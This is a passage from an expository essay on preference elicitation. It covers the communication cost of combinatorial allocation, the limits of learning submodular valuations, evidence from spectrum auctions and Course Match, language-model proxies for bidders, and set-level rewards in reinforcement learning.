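If any number of items can interact, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of items, whatever type of question is asked. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, count all the information that bidders have to send, so their results cover value queries, demand queries and every other type of question. They prove that finding the best division of n items between two bidders can require sending 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one bidder's complete valuation.

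Their proof pairs each valuation v with a rival valuation:

rival's value for S = v(all items) − v(all items except S)

If the first bidder values a combination T at v(T) and the rival values the remaining items at v(all items) − v(T), the total is always v(all items), however the items are divided. For example, a flight and a hotel might be worth 11 together and nothing apart to the first bidder. The rival then values either one, or both together, at 11, so all four ways of dividing them are worth 11. If the first bidder valued any one combination slightly more, giving them that combination would be the only best division. Nobody can rule this out without checking every combination.

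Accepting a worse division does little to reduce the communication needed. An auctioneer with two bidders can always get at least half of the best total value by selling everything as one package to whoever values it more, since neither bidder's share can be worth more to them than the whole. To guarantee more than half for 30 items, the bidders may have to send at least 155,117,520 bits. For some probability distributions over valuations, even the average amount of communication needed to beat the package sale grows exponentially with the number of items.

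Good approximations require far fewer numbers from the bidders when valuations have diminishing returns. With ten bidders, selling everything as one package guarantees only a tenth of the best total value. If all the valuations are submodular, the auctioneer can hand out the items one at a time, each to the bidder to whom it adds most. This guarantees half of the best total and takes 300 numbers for 30 items. Finding the exact best division of 30 items can still take more than 155 million numbers.

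Blum and colleagues point out that the second bidder can stand for a marketplace with discounts and package deals, so their results can apply even to an AI assistant, which usually serves one person. Nisan's shortcut of a single demand query still works if the total price or length is the sum over the parts, as is roughly true of the length of a reply. The exponential bounds matter when the parts interact in both their value to the user and their price or length.

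### Short preferences that are hard to discover

Blum and colleagues prove that even preferences with a short description can take a great many questions to learn. This does not follow from the bounds above, because most of the valuations behind them take an enormous amount of space to write down.

A grid of 20 rows and 20 columns holds 400 items. One bidder is happy with any complete row, and the other with any complete column. With only these preferences, they cannot both be happy, because every row crosses every column. A coin flip then labels each item heads or tails. The row bidder would also be happy with all the heads, and the column bidder with all the tails. Each bidder's preferences fit in a list of 21 combinations, and giving the heads to the row bidder and the tails to the column bidder satisfies both.

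Suppose the auctioneer knows everything except how the coins fell. Asking the row bidder about a combination with a complete row is pointless, since the answer is always yes. A useful question must therefore leave out at least one item from each of the 20 rows. The answer is yes only if all the missing items are tails, which has a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰. On average, the auctioneer needs at least 524,286 value queries. For n items, this minimum is about half of 2 to the power √n.

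Demand queries don't solve this. At any prices, the row bidder buys the cheapest combination that makes them happy, so the auctioneer learns something only if the heads cost less than every row. But the heads include about half of each row. For any row, there is at least an even chance that its heads cost at least half as much as the whole row. If this is true of two rows, the full set of heads costs at least as much as the cheapest row. The chance that it is true of fewer than two of the 20 rows is at most 21 in 2²⁰, so the auctioneer still needs at least about 25,000 questions on average.

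Predicting these bidders' answers is easy by comparison. A model based only on the rows and columns would almost always be right about a random combination, because random combinations rarely contain all the heads. But it would miss the only division that satisfies both bidders, and its best suggestion would satisfy just one.

### Choosing well without learning everything

In other cases, choosing takes far fewer questions than learning. For the collector who would pay 100 for a complete set and at most 50 for anything less, 22 questions are enough if the set has 20 items. The auctioneer asks the collector about the full set and each of the 20 combinations with one item missing, then asks the other bidder about the full set. Since an extra item never lowers the value, the answers also limit the value of every smaller combination.

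Blum and colleagues show that choosing a division is also easy when people want only small combinations. Suppose each of two bidders has a list of combinations they want, none with more than three items, and values any set of items at the highest-valued combination it contains. The best division gives each bidder one combination from their list, so at most six items matter. If the auctioneer assigns every item by a coin flip, the chance that all six go to the right bidder is at least 1/64. After 293 random divisions, the chance that at least one is as good as the best division is at least 99%.

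Each division takes one value query to each bidder, or 586 queries in total, however many items there are. With 100 items, asking one bidder about every combination of up to three would take 166,750 queries. The queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the auctioneer can make them all at once. But the number needed rises quickly with the size of the combinations. If combinations can have ten items, a random division succeeds about once in a million attempts.

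The largest gap is for what Blum and colleagues call almost-threshold preferences. The bidder is happy with any combination of at least a certain size, except for one particular combination of exactly that size. With 32 items, finding the exception can take 565,722,720 value queries. If two bidders both have such preferences, an auctioneer can divide the items optimally after only nine:

1. Find the first bidder's minimum size by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, which takes six questions.
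2. Find two combinations of that size that make the first bidder happy. Two questions are enough, because only one combination of that size can fail.
3. Ask whether the second bidder would be happy with everything outside the first of these combinations.

If the second bidder says yes, both are happy. If they say no, the auctioneer gives the first bidder the other combination. Either the second bidder just rejected their one exception and will be happy with what is left, or too few items remain to satisfy them in any division. The auctioneer never learns either exception. In general, the method takes 4 + log₂ n questions.

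### Learning from existing ratings

All these methods choose their questions. A developer with a fixed dataset has ratings only for the combinations that happen to be in it. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, study how well a model can learn a submodular valuation from such data. They allow the model to be completely wrong about a small share of combinations from the same source as the data. On the rest, its prediction f(S) must satisfy

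f(S) ≤ v(S) ≤ α × f(S)

for some factor α. A factor of 1 would mean perfect predictions.

If an extra item never lowers the value, Balcan and Harvey's method achieves an approximation factor proportional to √n, and the number of ratings it needs is roughly proportional to n. It relies on an earlier result that, for every such valuation, the items can be given weights so that the square root of a combination's total weight is always within a factor of √n of its value. Balcan and Harvey also prove that no efficient method can achieve a factor much below n^(1/3) for every source of data, even if it can choose its own questions. With 1,000 items, √n is about 32 and n^(1/3) is 10, so even the best possible predictions could be very rough.

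The lower limit comes from constructing a huge collection of combinations, each of which can have a high or low value regardless of the others, so knowing all the values but one does not reveal the last. *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013) adds that the same construction rules out a low average error. The valuations in this construction satisfy gross substitutes, the strict condition that economists rely on for prices, so no short bidding language can even approximate every valuation that meets this condition.

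Learning is much easier if items appear in the data independently of each other and no item adds more than a fixed amount. A simple algorithm can then estimate values to within a constant factor, because the values of random combinations are usually close to their average. In the valuations that Balcan and Harvey construct, almost all combinations of the same size have nearly the same value. A model could predict these values well just by counting items, but it couldn't tell which of two combinations of the same size is better.

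Comparisons have similar limits. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) studies when a model trained on comparisons of sampled combinations can predict which of two new ones is better. For additive valuations, the model can learn to do this however close the two values are. For submodular valuations in general, learning is guaranteed only when one combination's value exceeds the other's by a factor that grows almost as fast as n^(1/3).

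### Accurate models that choose badly

A model that predicts well on its data may still not help find the best combination. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* proves this for coverage valuations, under which a combination is worth the total weight of what it covers, as with radio licences that reach overlapping populations. A model can learn these valuations from samples to almost any accuracy, and the greedy algorithm gets 63% of the best value if it can look up the value of any combination. But with only a reasonable number of samples, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, whatever distribution the samples come from.

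As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a system has to compile a reading list of 100 articles, and a list is worth the number of the reader's questions it answers. There are ten groups of 100 articles. In each of the first nine groups, all the articles answer the same question, and that question differs from group to group. In the tenth, every article answers a different question, so there are 109 questions in all. There are also 10,000 survey articles, each of which gives a tiny part of the answer to every question. All 10,000 together answer every question, but a list of 100 of them is worth only about 1.

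The dataset contains ratings of two types of list:

- Short lists have at most one article from each group, so each is worth the number of articles in it.
- Very long lists include all the surveys, so each is worth 109.

A model can fit every rating perfectly and still contain no information about which group is good. The best reading list is the whole of the good group, worth 100. The safest choice for a system with this model is ten articles from each group, worth only 9 + 10 = 19. If the developer could choose the questions, nine would be enough, because two articles from the same group are worth 2 if the group is good and 1 if it isn't.

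The real proof has to work for every distribution of samples, so it assigns the items to groups at random. A sample of moderate size then rarely contains more than a few items from any one group, and the construction makes good and bad items equally valuable in such small numbers. A larger sample nearly always contains enough of the items that correspond to the surveys to hide the difference between good and bad items. The theorem holds even for a method with unlimited computing time, because the samples don't contain the necessary information.

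Some simpler valuations avoid the problem. From suitable samples, a system can choose almost optimally if values are additive or if a combination is worth only as much as its best item, though in the second case it cannot learn all the values. For submodular valuations in general, the best possible guarantee with n items is roughly n^(−1/4) of the best value, or a tenth with 10,000 items. Low curvature gives a better guarantee, the (1 − c)² that applies to fixed weights. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) proves the same (1 − c)² bound for methods that choose training data by scoring each example.

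### Fixed preference datasets

Developers often test a reward model on comparisons like those they trained it on. The theorem implies that doing well on this test is not enough to show that the model can find good responses. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that score higher than those in the data, and the data may contain nothing about how the parts of these higher-scoring responses work together.

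Choosing only among responses from the same source as the data is safer. Chen, Sun and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that a class of valuations allows good choices of this kind exactly when it is learnable in Balcan and Harvey's sense. This may help explain why, in the medical experiment, choosing the best of six answers by rubric score was safer than training on the score.

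The theorem concerns valuations constructed to be hard to learn, and it treats items as labels without content. A reward model that processes the articles' text would probably detect that 100 of them answer the same question. A developer can also collect new ratings of the responses that training produces, which is closer to choosing the questions. Both are good reasons to expect better results in practice, but neither guarantees them.

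### Recording what each response covers

*Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) restores a guarantee by using more information about each sample. The rater records which questions a reading list answers, not just how many. The learner can then tell that two articles from a bad group answer the same question, even if they never appear in the same list.

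Their method first estimates what each item covers. It takes all the samples that contain the item and keeps only what they all covered. It then looks for the best combination according to these estimates, and flips a coin to return either that combination or one of the original samples.

The method returns an old sample half the time to compensate for errors in its estimates. It can wrongly count a question as answered by an article only if every sampled list containing that article answered the question through another article. Such a question is probably easy to cover, so a typical sample covers it too. With high probability, the chosen combination and the old sample together cover at least as much as the best combination does, so picking between them with a coin flip achieves at least half of the best value on average.

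This assumes that the method can solve the estimated problem exactly. With an efficient algorithm for that step, the guarantee is about 32%. If the samples are random lists of exactly the permitted length, another version gets close to 63% under mild conditions on the numbers of items and questions. The general guarantee needs three assumptions about the samples:

- No sample has more items than the system may choose.
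- Every item appears reasonably often.
- Items are negatively correlated, which roughly means that the presence of one does not make others more likely.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed fraction is possible if any one of these assumptions fails. The last assumption is the hardest to meet with language models, because good features tend to occur together. A developer may therefore have to create some of the responses by adding and removing parts at random.

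Many rubric datasets could already provide part of this information, because a judge checks each criterion separately, but it is lost if the developer stores only the total. The developer would need to keep the verdict on each criterion and also record which parts the response contained. This applies the theorem by analogy, and it works only where the value of a response is close to a coverage function. If one criterion is worthless without another, a list of what each response covers does not show how much the combination is worth.

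### Inexact answers

The methods of Conitzer, Erginbas, Blum, Chen and their colleagues all assume exact answers. The method of Chen and colleagues is especially sensitive to omissions. If one rater forgets to mark a question as answered, the method treats every article in that list as failing to answer it. The impossibility results also assume exact answers, but this makes them stronger, since errors would only make the task harder.

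Noise makes interactions among many features hard to measure. In the recipe example, 25 ratings per version gave each average a standard error of 0.4 and the interaction between two features a standard error of 0.8. An interaction among three features combines eight averages, so its standard error is 0.4 × √8, or about 1.1. For five features it is about 2.3. Testing all the interactions among up to three of 30 criteria would take 4,525 × 25 = 113,125 ratings, and most interactions of one point would still go undetected.

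Some methods tolerate noise in the values. The one in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) recovers a small number of interactions using questions fixed in advance, and the number of questions again grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. But Erginbas and colleagues note that this method assumes the interactions are spread at random over the possible combinations. Interactions in a rubric are more likely to cluster around a few essential criteria.

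Small errors can also remove the advantages of diminishing returns. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) reports that if answers can differ from a submodular valuation by a fixed percentage, however small, then in some cases no method can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value without asking exponentially many questions.

The errors in those cases are constant, so asking again about the same combination gives the same wrong answer. Random disagreement between raters is less harmful because it averages out over enough people, but a bias they share, such as a preference for longer answers, remains however many people the developer asks.

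## Putting the questions to people

Even a method that needs few questions depends on people being able and willing to answer them. In spectrum auctions and course registration, people who are asked to value combinations mostly value a few and leave out the rest.

### Missing bids

In the final round of the United Kingdom's 2013 auction of mobile phone frequencies, a bidder could bid on about 750 packages of licences. *Spectrum auction design* (Bichler, Goeree and colleagues, 2014) reports that bidders named between 8 and 62 each. The auction used XOR bids, and the auctioneer treated any package without a bid as worth nothing to that bidder. This is unlikely to have been true of the hundreds of packages each bidder left out.

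Auction researchers call this the missing-bids problem. In some Canadian auctions with more than 100 licences, bidders could not bid on every combination because the auctioneer accepted at most 2,000 bids from each bidder.

Bichler and colleagues measured the damage in a laboratory. Students of computer science, mathematics, physics and mechanical engineering played for real money in groups of four. Each auction sold 24 licences, six in each of four frequency bands. Licences in the same band were complements. If one was worth 100, two were worth 320, three 450 and four 550. Licences in different bands did not interact. A package could contain zero to six licences from each band, so there were 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 possible packages.

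In some auctions, participants could bid on any package. In others, they used a compact language that offered only packages of two, four or six licences within a band. This language allowed one winning bid per band and added the winning bids across bands, so there were 12 possible bids instead of 2,400. A third type was the older simultaneous multi-round auction, in which participants bid on single licences and prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. The table shows the total value achieved as a share of the best possible.

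| What participants could bid on | Winners pay what they bid | Winners pay a lower, calculated price |
|---|---|---|
| Single licences, rising prices | 98.5% | – |
| 12 packages, rising prices | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| 12 packages, sealed bids | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Any package, rising prices | – | 89.3% |
| Any package, sealed bids | 88.6% | 91.8% |

Letting participants bid on any package lowered the result by about seven percentage points, while the payment rule and the choice between rising prices and sealed bids made no significant difference. With sealed bids on any package, participants bid on only 2.4% of the packages, or about 58, even though a spreadsheet listed the value of every package and they had at least 20 minutes. Bidding would be much harder for a company that has to estimate each value from a business plan.

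The gaps also multiply, because the share of possible allocations an auctioneer can consider is the product of the bidders' shares, as Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz point out in *Taming the Communication and Computation Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions*. With four bidders at 2.4% each, the auctioneer can consider about one allocation in three million. The bids people submit are probably among their better ones, which is why the auctions still achieved around 90%. But the submitted packages often didn't fit together, and in the version with rising prices, 5% of the licences went unsold although every bidder valued every licence.

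The researchers who designed the compact language had also designed the values, so they knew that adding up the bands was correct. A developer may not have that knowledge. If the parts had interacted, a language that adds them up would have done worse.

Bidding on single licences did best, which is more surprising given the strong complements. In this format, someone who bids 150 on each of two licences in the hope of a pair may win only one, which is worth just 100 on its own. The students handled this risk well, with those who had high values taking more of it than those who had low values. A later laboratory study by Bedard, Goeree and Zhang (2020) found the opposite, with sealed bids more efficient across a range of settings, partly because they protected bidders from such losses.

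Neither result supports adding up separate scores in a reward. Bidders on single licences can watch prices and change their bids as their combination takes shape, but a rater who scores criteria one at a time never sees which combination the scores will produce, and so cannot compensate.

### Starting from a good combination

Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz describe a language called FUEL that makes large auctions manageable. A bidder names one base package and its price, then states how much the price should change if they get more or fewer licences in each area. The price of any other package is the base price plus the adjustments for each area. In a planned American auction with 14 licences in each of 406 areas, a bidder could have priced all 15⁴⁰⁶ packages with 5,685 numbers. A bidder can submit several base packages, only one of which can win. The regulator chose a standard format instead,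 so the evidence for FUEL comes from simulations.

Some evidence from real bidders suggests that such sums can fit well. In the sealed-bid phase of Canada's 2014 auction, a linear model described most bidders' package bids almost perfectly. However, those bids covered only the packages that bidders chose to name, which may all have been variations on one plan.

In the trip example, adjustments to a base package are correct for single changes but fail for a swap. Suppose the base is flight A with a hotel, worth 11. Removing the flight or the hotel lowers the value by 11, and adding flight B or a second hotel adds 0. But if the traveller swaps flight A for flight B, the adjustments give 11 − 11 + 0 = 0, although the new trip is worth 10. The traveller needs a second base package for flight B.

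A developer could collect feedback in the same way by showing a rater a good complete answer and asking what each change would add or take away. The rater would then judge each part alongside the parts it depends on, but would still need a separate starting answer for a different approach. This proposal is an inference from auctions.

### Course schedules

Business schools have to assign places on popular courses, usually without charging for them. In Course Match, a system adopted by the Wharton School and Columbia Business School, students give each course a value and can add a bonus or a penalty for any pair of courses. The system then simulates a market in which students have nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and it searches for prices at which their demand roughly matches the available places. Each student receives the best schedule they can afford, according to their reported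 values. In effect, Course Match uses those values to answer demand queries on the student's behalf, so a mistake in them can lead to the wrong schedule.

The language is a polynomial with terms for single courses and pairs, so it can't express some common preferences. Suppose a student values having Fridays free at 20 points. One Friday course lowers the value of their schedule by 20 points, and so do two or three, since the day is lost either way. With two such courses, the student can subtract 20 points for each and add 20 back for the pair. Three courses form three pairs, so the same adjustments give −60 + 60 = 0, and the system applies no penalty for a full Friday.

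Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested Course Match on Wharton students, using the students' own preferences, before the school adopted it. The students reported their values for 25 courses and then chose between pairs of complete schedules, which gave a separate measure of their preferences. On average, students preferred their Course Match schedules to those from the school's previous system, in which they bid points for courses. They also envied each other's schedules less under Course Match. Budish and Kessler conclude that the reports were accurate enough to bring these benefits.

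The reports were far from complete, though. On average, students gave values to only about half of the courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs. More than half of the students adjusted no pairs. When students chose between two schedules, their choice agreed with their reported values about 84% of the time.

Students who made no adjustments may have had nearly additive values, or they may have found the adjustments tedious or hard to put into numbers. Budish and Kessler found that students had more trouble reporting how much they preferred one course to another than reporting which one they preferred. A blank field is therefore weak evidence that there is no interaction, and a developer who gives experts an optional box for "criteria that depend on each other" should expect most of them to leave it empty.

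### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Instead of waiting for people to volunteer the important combinations, a system can ask about them. Adaptive elicitation uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

1. Ask a few opening questions.
2. Fit a model that predicts the value of every combination from the answers.
3. Find the combination that looks best according to the model.
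4. Ask the person what it is worth.
5. Add the answer to the data and return to step 2.

The process stops when it reaches a limit on questions, or when the model predicts that no other combination is better than one the person has already valued.

Suppose a system has to choose two items for the trip and starts with the additive weights calculated earlier, which put the two flights first. The system asks what that pair is worth, and the traveller says 0. It then asks about flight A with a hotel, and the traveller says 11. The system finds the best pair in two questions, even though an additive model suggested both pairs.

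The loop is good at correcting combinations that the model overrates, because they rank highest and the system asks about them, but it can miss combinations that the model underrates. If the opening questions had been about single items, all five answers would have been 0 and the model would have had nothing to suggest. Some systems therefore rank combinations by their highest plausible value, so that the system also asks about combinations whose value is uncertain.

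In 2004, Benoît Hudson and Tuomas Sandholm used simulated auctions to measure how much adaptive questions reduce the information an auctioneer must collect. Their auctioneer tracked the upper and lower limits that the answers placed on each value. As the number of items grew, the share of the possible information it had to collect shrank towards zero. The total amount collected still grew, but far more slowly than the number of combinations.

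*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) describes an auction that runs the loop with a learned model for each bidder. In simulations, it found better allocations than the combinatorial clock auction, which has rising prices, allows bids on any package, and did poorly in the laboratory. It needed only a small number of value queries per bidder, but the first queries were about random packages, and a real bidder may find it hard to value a package that no business plan would include.

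### Asking about prices first and values later

*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction that avoids random packages by starting with demand queries, in which bidders see prices and say what they would buy. The auction asks up to 40 of these, then up to 60 value queries about packages that look promising. The paper compares it with three other designs, each limited to 100 questions per bidder, using simulated bidders who answered without error. The table shows how far each design's result fell short of the best possible total value.

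| Simulated market | Prices, then values | Values only | Prices only, chosen by a model | Combinatorial clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00% | – | 1.77% | 9.60% |
| Local synergies | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% |
| Single region | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% |
| Many regions | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% |

The market with many regions, which imitates Canada's 2014 auction, is the most realistic. The improvement there was two to three percentage points. That is worth over $100 million in an auction of this size, but is much smaller in relative terms than the improvement in the simpler markets.

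The order matters because a bidder's choices at given prices lead the model towards packages the bidder might want, but don't reveal their exact values. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions no number of these demand queries can secure much more than half of the best total value. Asking for exact values fills this gap once the model has identified promising packages. Reversing the order increased the loss by up to five points.

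A separate test shows why random packages are poor training data. The researchers trained models of one bidder on 60 random value queries, on 60 demand queries, or on a mix of 20 value queries and 40 demand queries. They then tested the models on random packages and on packages the bidder would choose at some set of prices.

| Training data | Error on random packages | Error on packages the bidder would choose |
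|---|---|---|
| 60 random values | 0.052 | 0.236 |
| 60 choices at given prices | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 20 values and 40 choices | 0.037 | 0.044 |

The model trained on random values does fairly well on random packages, but its error is more than four times as large on the packages that matter. A reward model tested only on typical responses could have the same weakness.

Switching from prices to values can make the result worse even though it gives the auctioneer more information, because the auctioneer may compare a lower limit on one bidder's value with another bidder's exact value. Suppose bidder 1 asked for a package at a price of 10 but would have paid 50. The auctioneer knows only that the package is worth at least 10 to bidder 1. Bidder 2 then states an exact value of 20 for an overlapping package. The auctioneer compares 10 with 20, gives the items to bidder 2, and loses 30 in value.

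Soumalias and colleagues solve this with a question they call the bridge bid. After the demand queries, the auctioneer first asks each bidder for the exact value of the package they are about to receive. Bidder 1 answers 50 and keeps the items. If bidders answer truthfully, the final result cannot be worse than the result of the demand queries alone. In the market with many regions, leaving out the bridge bid lowered efficiency by 7.3 points at the switch to value queries, and the auction needed 20 more value queries to recover.

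### Language models that answer for people

Forty demand queries are a lot to ask of a person unless the stakes are high, as in a spectrum auction. People find it easier to describe what they want in ordinary words, and a language model can act as a proxy that turns the description into values or answers questions for them.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this in small auctions of six items, such as headphones and tablets or jams and chutneys. The bidders were simulated rather than real people. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 27 bidders, answered questions for them, and also served as the proxy.

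For comparison, the researchers used Lahaie and Parkes's algorithm for learning XOR bids. They counted how many exchanges with each bidder it took to reach 75% of the best total value.

| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| It also guesses the values of other packages | 4 |
| It also begins with an open question | 2 |

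The claim of five times fewer questions is based on this table. The second row shows that letting the language model choose the questions saved almost no questions. The saving began when the model filled in values that nobody had stated.

Huang and colleagues limit the harm from wrong guesses in two ways. They multiply each guess by 0.75, which makes the proxy less likely to bid more than a package is worth. In a hybrid version, the proxy also returns to the classical algorithm after ten rounds and shrinks the guesses by another 5% each round, until only stated values remain. A guess of 10 enters the auction as 7.5 and counts for about 2.7 after 20 rounds of shrinking. The hybrid gets a good approximation early and still reaches the best allocation, although it needs about ten more exchanges than the classical algorithm to learn a bidder's values exactly.

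The other study, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is about course assignment. Each student writes one paragraph, which might mention a free day, two courses that go well together or two that overlap. A proxy reads the paragraph and answers about 300 questions of the form "which of these two schedules is better?" A model of the student's values learns from those answers and from the student's entries in Course Match.

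The students in this experiment were simulated too. Their numerical values came from a simulator that reproduces the mistakes in Budish and Kessler's experiment, and a language model turned the numbers into a paragraph. Every course had unlimited places, so the test measured how well the system learned a student's values without competition for places.

With the proxy, students got schedules worth 19.3% more to them than those based on their Course Match entries alone. The schedule was better for 74% of students and worse for 26%. A system that asked the simulated students 20 such questions directly raised the value of their schedules by 14.2%. The proxy was right in about 72% of comparisons when it had to list relevant preferences, complements and substitutes before answering. Without this step it was right in about 60%, and the improvement in schedules was no longer significant.

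Both studies mostly used small models from 2024, and current ones would probably read the descriptions more accurately. But even a more accurate model cannot find a preference that the person left out. Neither study shows what real people would leave out, because in both a language model wrote the descriptions, either from a full specification or with instructions to cover substitutes and complements. The Wharton students had a field for every pair of courses but mentioned hardly any substitutes or complements.

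### When the proxy fills the gaps

Every system described here has a rule for combinations that the person hasn't valued. An auction with XOR bids counts them as worthless, and Course Match assumes that courses don't interact unless the student says so. These rules are often wrong, but they are visible. A language model instead supplies an interaction that seems plausible, based on what people in its training data tend to want, and this guess looks just like something the person said.

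An experiment can easily miss this error when a language model also plays the person, because the proxy and the simulated bidder rely on the same assumptions about which jams go together. Huang and colleagues checked that a model from another company, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave similar values for the same descriptions. This makes it less likely that the values were a quirk of one model, but both models could still be wrong about a particular buyer.

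The results on course schedules hint that the proxy's errors follow a pattern. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues also tested artificial proxies that made mistakes at random.

| Proxy | Correct comparisons | Change in schedule value |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 55% | −14.2% |
| Random mistakes | 60% | +4.3% |
| Random mistakes | 65% | +18.0% |
| Random mistakes | 70% | +26.5% |
| Language model | 72% | +19.3% |

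The language model was right slightly more often than the artificial proxy with 70% accuracy, yet it helped less. The difference is close to the margin of error, but we would expect it if the language model kept making the same mistakes. A repeated mistake about one pair of courses doesn't cancel out over 300 comparisons the way random mistakes tend to.

### Checking the combinations that decide the choice

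The bridge bid suggests an easy safeguard, which is to ask the person directly about the combination the system is about to choose. Suppose an assistant is planning a weekend for someone who wrote that they like good hotels and good food. It estimates that a better hotel is worth 30 to them, a special dinner 35 and a food tour 25, and the budget covers two of the three. If it assumes that a pair is worth the sum of its parts, it gets these totals.

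| Plan | Estimated value | Interaction that would make it the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel and dinner | 65 | Already the best |
| Dinner and tour | 60 | More than +5 |
| Hotel and tour | 55 | More than +10 |

The assistant should first ask about the hotel and the dinner together. If the person says they would barely notice the hotel after a long dinner, that plan may be worth only 50, and dinner with the tour then ranks highest. The assistant also has to ask about dinner with the tour, because eating on the tour may spoil the dinner.

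Asking only about the leading plan would miss complements in other plans. For example, the tour might start at the better hotel, which would save an early journey and make the two worth 70 together. The last column shows how large such an interaction would have to be to change the choice. To keep the number of questions small, the assistant should ask only about plans that a plausible interaction could lift to first place.

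In the course study, the proxy already lists the complements and substitutes it considers in its reasoning step. A developer could start from this list, showing the person the ones that affect the choice and asking whether they are right. But people may agree too readily with an explanation written for them, so a neutral question is safer, such as "Would you rather have the hotel and the dinner, or the dinner and the tour?" The format should stay the same throughout, as in the four-version test.

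Direct questions help only if people know the answer. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, when a combination turns out better than the consumer expected, she cannot tell which part made it better, so her opinion of one good can change because of another. This can happen even between two goods she has never had together, if she has had each of them with some third good. She learns fastest from combinations that break up the usual pairings.

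Someone planning a weekend has to imagine the hotel and the dinner together, and may guess wrong, but a rater giving feedback on a language model can read the finished combination before judging it. If a proxy treats a dose and the evidence for it as both necessary in an answer, the developer can test this by asking a rater to compare the answer with and without the evidence. For the combinations that determine what training rewards, a few such comparisons by people are more useful than hundreds of answers from a proxy.

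## Training on scores for whole sets

A developer can train a model on judgments of finished combinations by giving one reward to a whole set of responses. This matters most when a user wants several answers, such as eight ideas for a birthday present.

### Why separate scores reward repetition

When a reward model scores each response separately, training raises the expected reward,

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

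where each p is the probability that the model gives a response and each r is that response's reward. This is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best response. If one present idea scores 0.90 and twenty others score 0.89, the reward favours a model that suggests the same present every time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model works against this, but it also limits what the model can learn.

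Scoring a set by its average reward doesn't change the training objective. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that the expected average over several independent responses equals the expected reward of one. They reserve the term "set reinforcement learning" for set scores that can't be replaced by a fixed score for each response. Under such a score, the worth of a response depends on what else the model tends to write, so the same response can be worth more or less as training proceeds.

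### From a set's score to a response's credit

The algorithm still has to decide which responses to make more probable. *Poly-EPO* gives a general recipe:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt.
2. Form all 70 subsets of four.
3. Score each subset.
4. Subtract the average score of the 70 subsets from each score. The result is the subset's advantage.
5. Credit each response with the average advantage of the 35 subsets that contain it.
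6. Use these credits in a standard algorithm such as GRPO, which makes responses with positive credit more probable.

On average, this moves the model in the direction that raises the expected set score. It needs no more responses than ordinary training, because the subsets are all drawn from the same eight. If scoring every subset is impractical, the developer can score a random selection.

With these numbers, a response's credit is half the difference between the average score of the subsets that contain it and the average score of those that don't. The weights of the best additive fit came from the same comparison. Set training therefore also gives each response one number, but recalculates it for every new batch.

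Suppose a model writes three responses. Two are copies of the same idea, with quality 1, and the third is a different idea with quality 0.6. We score each pair by multiplying its average quality by half the number of distinct ideas in it. The two copies score 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and either copy paired with the other idea scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The three scores average 0.7, so the pairs' advantages are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

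| Response | Quality | Credit from separate scores | Credit from set scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Second copy | 1 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Different idea | 0.6 | −0.27 | +0.10 |

The repeated idea becomes more common under separate scores and less common under set scores. But this set score rewards a different response even when it is poor. The third response would get positive credit at any quality above 0.

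With eight responses, this scoring can reward a wrong answer. Suppose seven responses are correct and identical, and the eighth is wrong but uses a new method. A subset of four that includes the wrong response scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, and one without it scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The wrong response therefore gets a credit of +0.06, and each correct one gets about −0.01. The researchers intend this, because a method that fails today may succeed after more training. The reward makes less sense if the score is meant to measure what eight answers are worth to a user.

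### Complements between responses

The same credit rule works for complements. In the trip example, three responses offer flight A, flight B and a hotel. Scored separately, each is worth 0, so the model can't learn anything from the scores. The three pairs are worth 11 (flight A and the hotel), 10 (flight B and the hotel) and 0 (both flights), with an average of 7. The hotel gets a credit of (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, flight A gets −1.5 and flight B gets −2. The model should offer more hotels, since this batch has too few.

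The model cannot learn to reliably offer exactly one of each, though, because it writes each response without seeing the others. If it offers flight A with probability p and a hotel otherwise, two responses form a trip with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. With four responses, the chance of getting at least one of each is at most 87.5%. When the parts belong together, it is better to have the model write the whole set in one response and score that.

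### Mean reward times diversity

The set score in the example is a polychromic objective, the form that Hamid and colleagues introduced:

(average reward of the set) × (diversity of the set)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Because they are multiplied together, a set of identical successes scores low, as does a varied set of failures. In this version, diversity is 0 when all the attempts match.

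They tested it on simulated agents that follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a grid of rooms. Two attempts counted as different if the agent visited a different set of rooms in each. The table compares the success rates with the best result from four versions of standard algorithms, two of which had a bonus for trying rare actions. The last two columns show the results when the agents started from unfamiliar positions.

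| Task | Best standard method | Polychromic | Best standard method, new start | Polychromic, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
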